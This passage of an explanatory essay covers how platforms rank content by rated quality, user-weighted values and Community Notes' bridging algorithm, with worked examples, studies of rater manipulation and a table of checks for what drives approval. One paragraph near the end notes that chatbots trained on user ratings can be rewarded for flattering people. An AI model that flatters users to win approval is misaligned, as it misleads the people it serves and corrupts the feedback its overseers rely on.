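This sensitivity lets companies choose a question that produces the answers they want. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. That makes the question useful for finding misinformation, but the answers are not independent evidence that those measures were right.

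Quality ratings do not depend on who is looking at an item. Paid raters, or models trained on their ratings, might score an article for how informative it is. Their effects on engagement can take months to appear:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and risen after three months |
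| Facebook removed some quality measures from ranking | Activity was about 0.4% higher after a month | Activity was lower after two years |

A company that ran only a two-week A/B test would probably have made the wrong decision in both cases, even if it cared only about engagement. The later results suggest that quality helps keep people on a platform, but they do not show that users agree with the raters about what quality is.

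### Ranking by stated values

Asking about one post at a time is tiring, and Kim and colleagues note that the answers are hard to apply to other posts. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ask about broader values instead. They use 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition and power. GPT-4o rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The post's score is

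score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each w is a weight and each v is a rating. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.25, power to −1 and everything else to 0. A post about a volunteer nurse that rates 5 for caring scores 5. A post that rates 4 for caring but also 3 for power, because its author is boasting about a donation, scores 1. It ranks below a post about a village festival, which rates 6 for tradition and scores 1.5.

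The researchers tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two versions of their own Twitter feed, one ranked by engagement and the other by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders, and the rate was 63.4%. It was 72.6% for people who changed one slider and 61.5% for those who changed more.

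The value-ranked feeds in the second experiment had almost no correlation with Twitter's own order. The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see. But a random shuffle would also be uncorrelated with Twitter's order, so the recognition tests are better evidence that the sliders do something meaningful. Those tests still do not show whether people would be glad to have such a feed after a month. A post can also express caring and be false, so this method needs a separate check on accuracy.

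### Agreement across divides

Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch, uses patterns of agreement among raters to interpret their approval. Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, write notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A note that attacks one party may collect many helpful ratings from supporters of the other, so the algorithm looks for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree, an approach called *bridging*.

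Wojcik and colleagues, who developed the algorithm at Twitter, predict each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful.

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- i_u, the user intercept, is how lenient a particular rater is.
- i_n, the note intercept, is how helpful people find the note after the formula has allowed for leniency and viewpoint.
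- f_u and f_n, the user and note factors, are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software infers these positions from past ratings, without asking about anyone's politics. It chooses the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. The penalty is five times as heavy for μ and the intercepts as for the factors, so the software attributes support to shared viewpoints where it can. A note gets a high intercept only if it has support that viewpoints do not explain. X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.40.

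Suppose 900 raters are on the left, with a factor of 1, and 100 are on the right, with a factor of −1. Let μ be 0.2, and assume that nobody is unusually lenient. Leaving out the penalties, the formula treats two notes as follows:

| | Partisan note | Plain correction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 95% | 75% |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 5% | 65% |
| Helpful ratings overall | 86% | 74% |
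| Midpoint between the two sides (μ + i_n) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Note intercept (i_n) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Note factor (f_n) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

An earlier version of the system required only that 84% of ratings be "helpful", so it would have displayed the partisan note and hidden the plain correction.

The algorithm also tries to exclude unreliable raters. After a first run, it removes people whose early ratings matched the outcome less than 66% of the time, then runs again. This removes careless raters, but also people who were right when most others were wrong.

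### Evidence on Community Notes

In a survey experiment in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction for notes chosen by the 84% rule was 22%. Twitter used this survey to choose between algorithms, so the new algorithm's result may have been partly luck. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, although the researchers set a lower minimum score for these notes than Twitter required for public display. In a later test on Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

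Raters' agreement on a note often breaks down once the note is public. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied 437,396 notes in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. X displayed 10% of them, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. After a note appeared, raters who usually agreed with its author became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more negative. Some of the notes may have deserved to disappear, but the researchers' analysis suggests that opposition from people with different views played a substantial part.

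Organised campaigns can add to this. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, though we can't be sure the campaign was the cause.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it left more than 40% unpublished in every condition they tested, so lack of data seems to be a bigger problem than the formula. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the filter no longer identified those raters as unusual, and every note the algorithm published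 was unhelpful. Real raters who try to sabotage notes may be less persistent than the simulated ones.

Waiting for agreement also delays notes. Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours before a note appears, by which time most people who will see the post have seen it. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) argues that the features that make the system credible also limit its usefulness on polarising subjects.

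### Why agreement is not proof

People on both sides can share a mistake. If 80% of left-wing and 80% of right-wing raters approve of a note that says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, its intercept in the example would be 0.6 and X would display it. A correct note may also never appear if its subject divides the two sides. The algorithm uses only one scale of viewpoints, so it can miss other divisions, such as one between doctors and everyone else.

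A chatbot developer could fit the same formula to ratings of answers and train on each answer's intercept. This should reduce the reward for telling one political group what it wants to hear, but not the reward for flattery if people in every group enjoy it.

### Matching checks to motives

The last column of this table describes the result that would point to each motive or influence.

| Motive or influence | Check | Result to look for |
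|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Repeat the pair days later, or offer "no preference" | The person agrees with their earlier choice about half the time, or declines to choose |
| Preference constructed on the spot | Reword the question | The choice changes with the wording |
| Inattention to accuracy | Ask about a specific claim before asking for a preference | The person's choices differ from those they make without the question |
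| Position on the page | Swap the order | The person picks the same side instead of the same answer |
| Earlier votes | Hide the score from a random half of voters | The two halves vote differently |
| Pleasing an audience | Make responses private for a random half of users | People approve of different things in private |
| Interest | Ask separately whether the item is interesting and whether it is true | "Interesting, but probably false" |
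| Habit | Ask the next day whether the person stands by the share | They would take it back, or do not remember it |
| Loyalty to one's own side | Compare approval across groups that usually disagree | Nearly all the support comes from one side |
| Taste for length or polish | Plant pairs in which the longer or more polished answer is worse | The person still picks it |
| Enjoyment of flattery | Have an uninvolved person rate the same answer, and ask the user again once the consequences are known | The uninvolved person rates it lower, or the user's rating falls |
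| Politeness at the end of a chat | Ask whether the answer solved the problem | The person gave a heart but says it did not |
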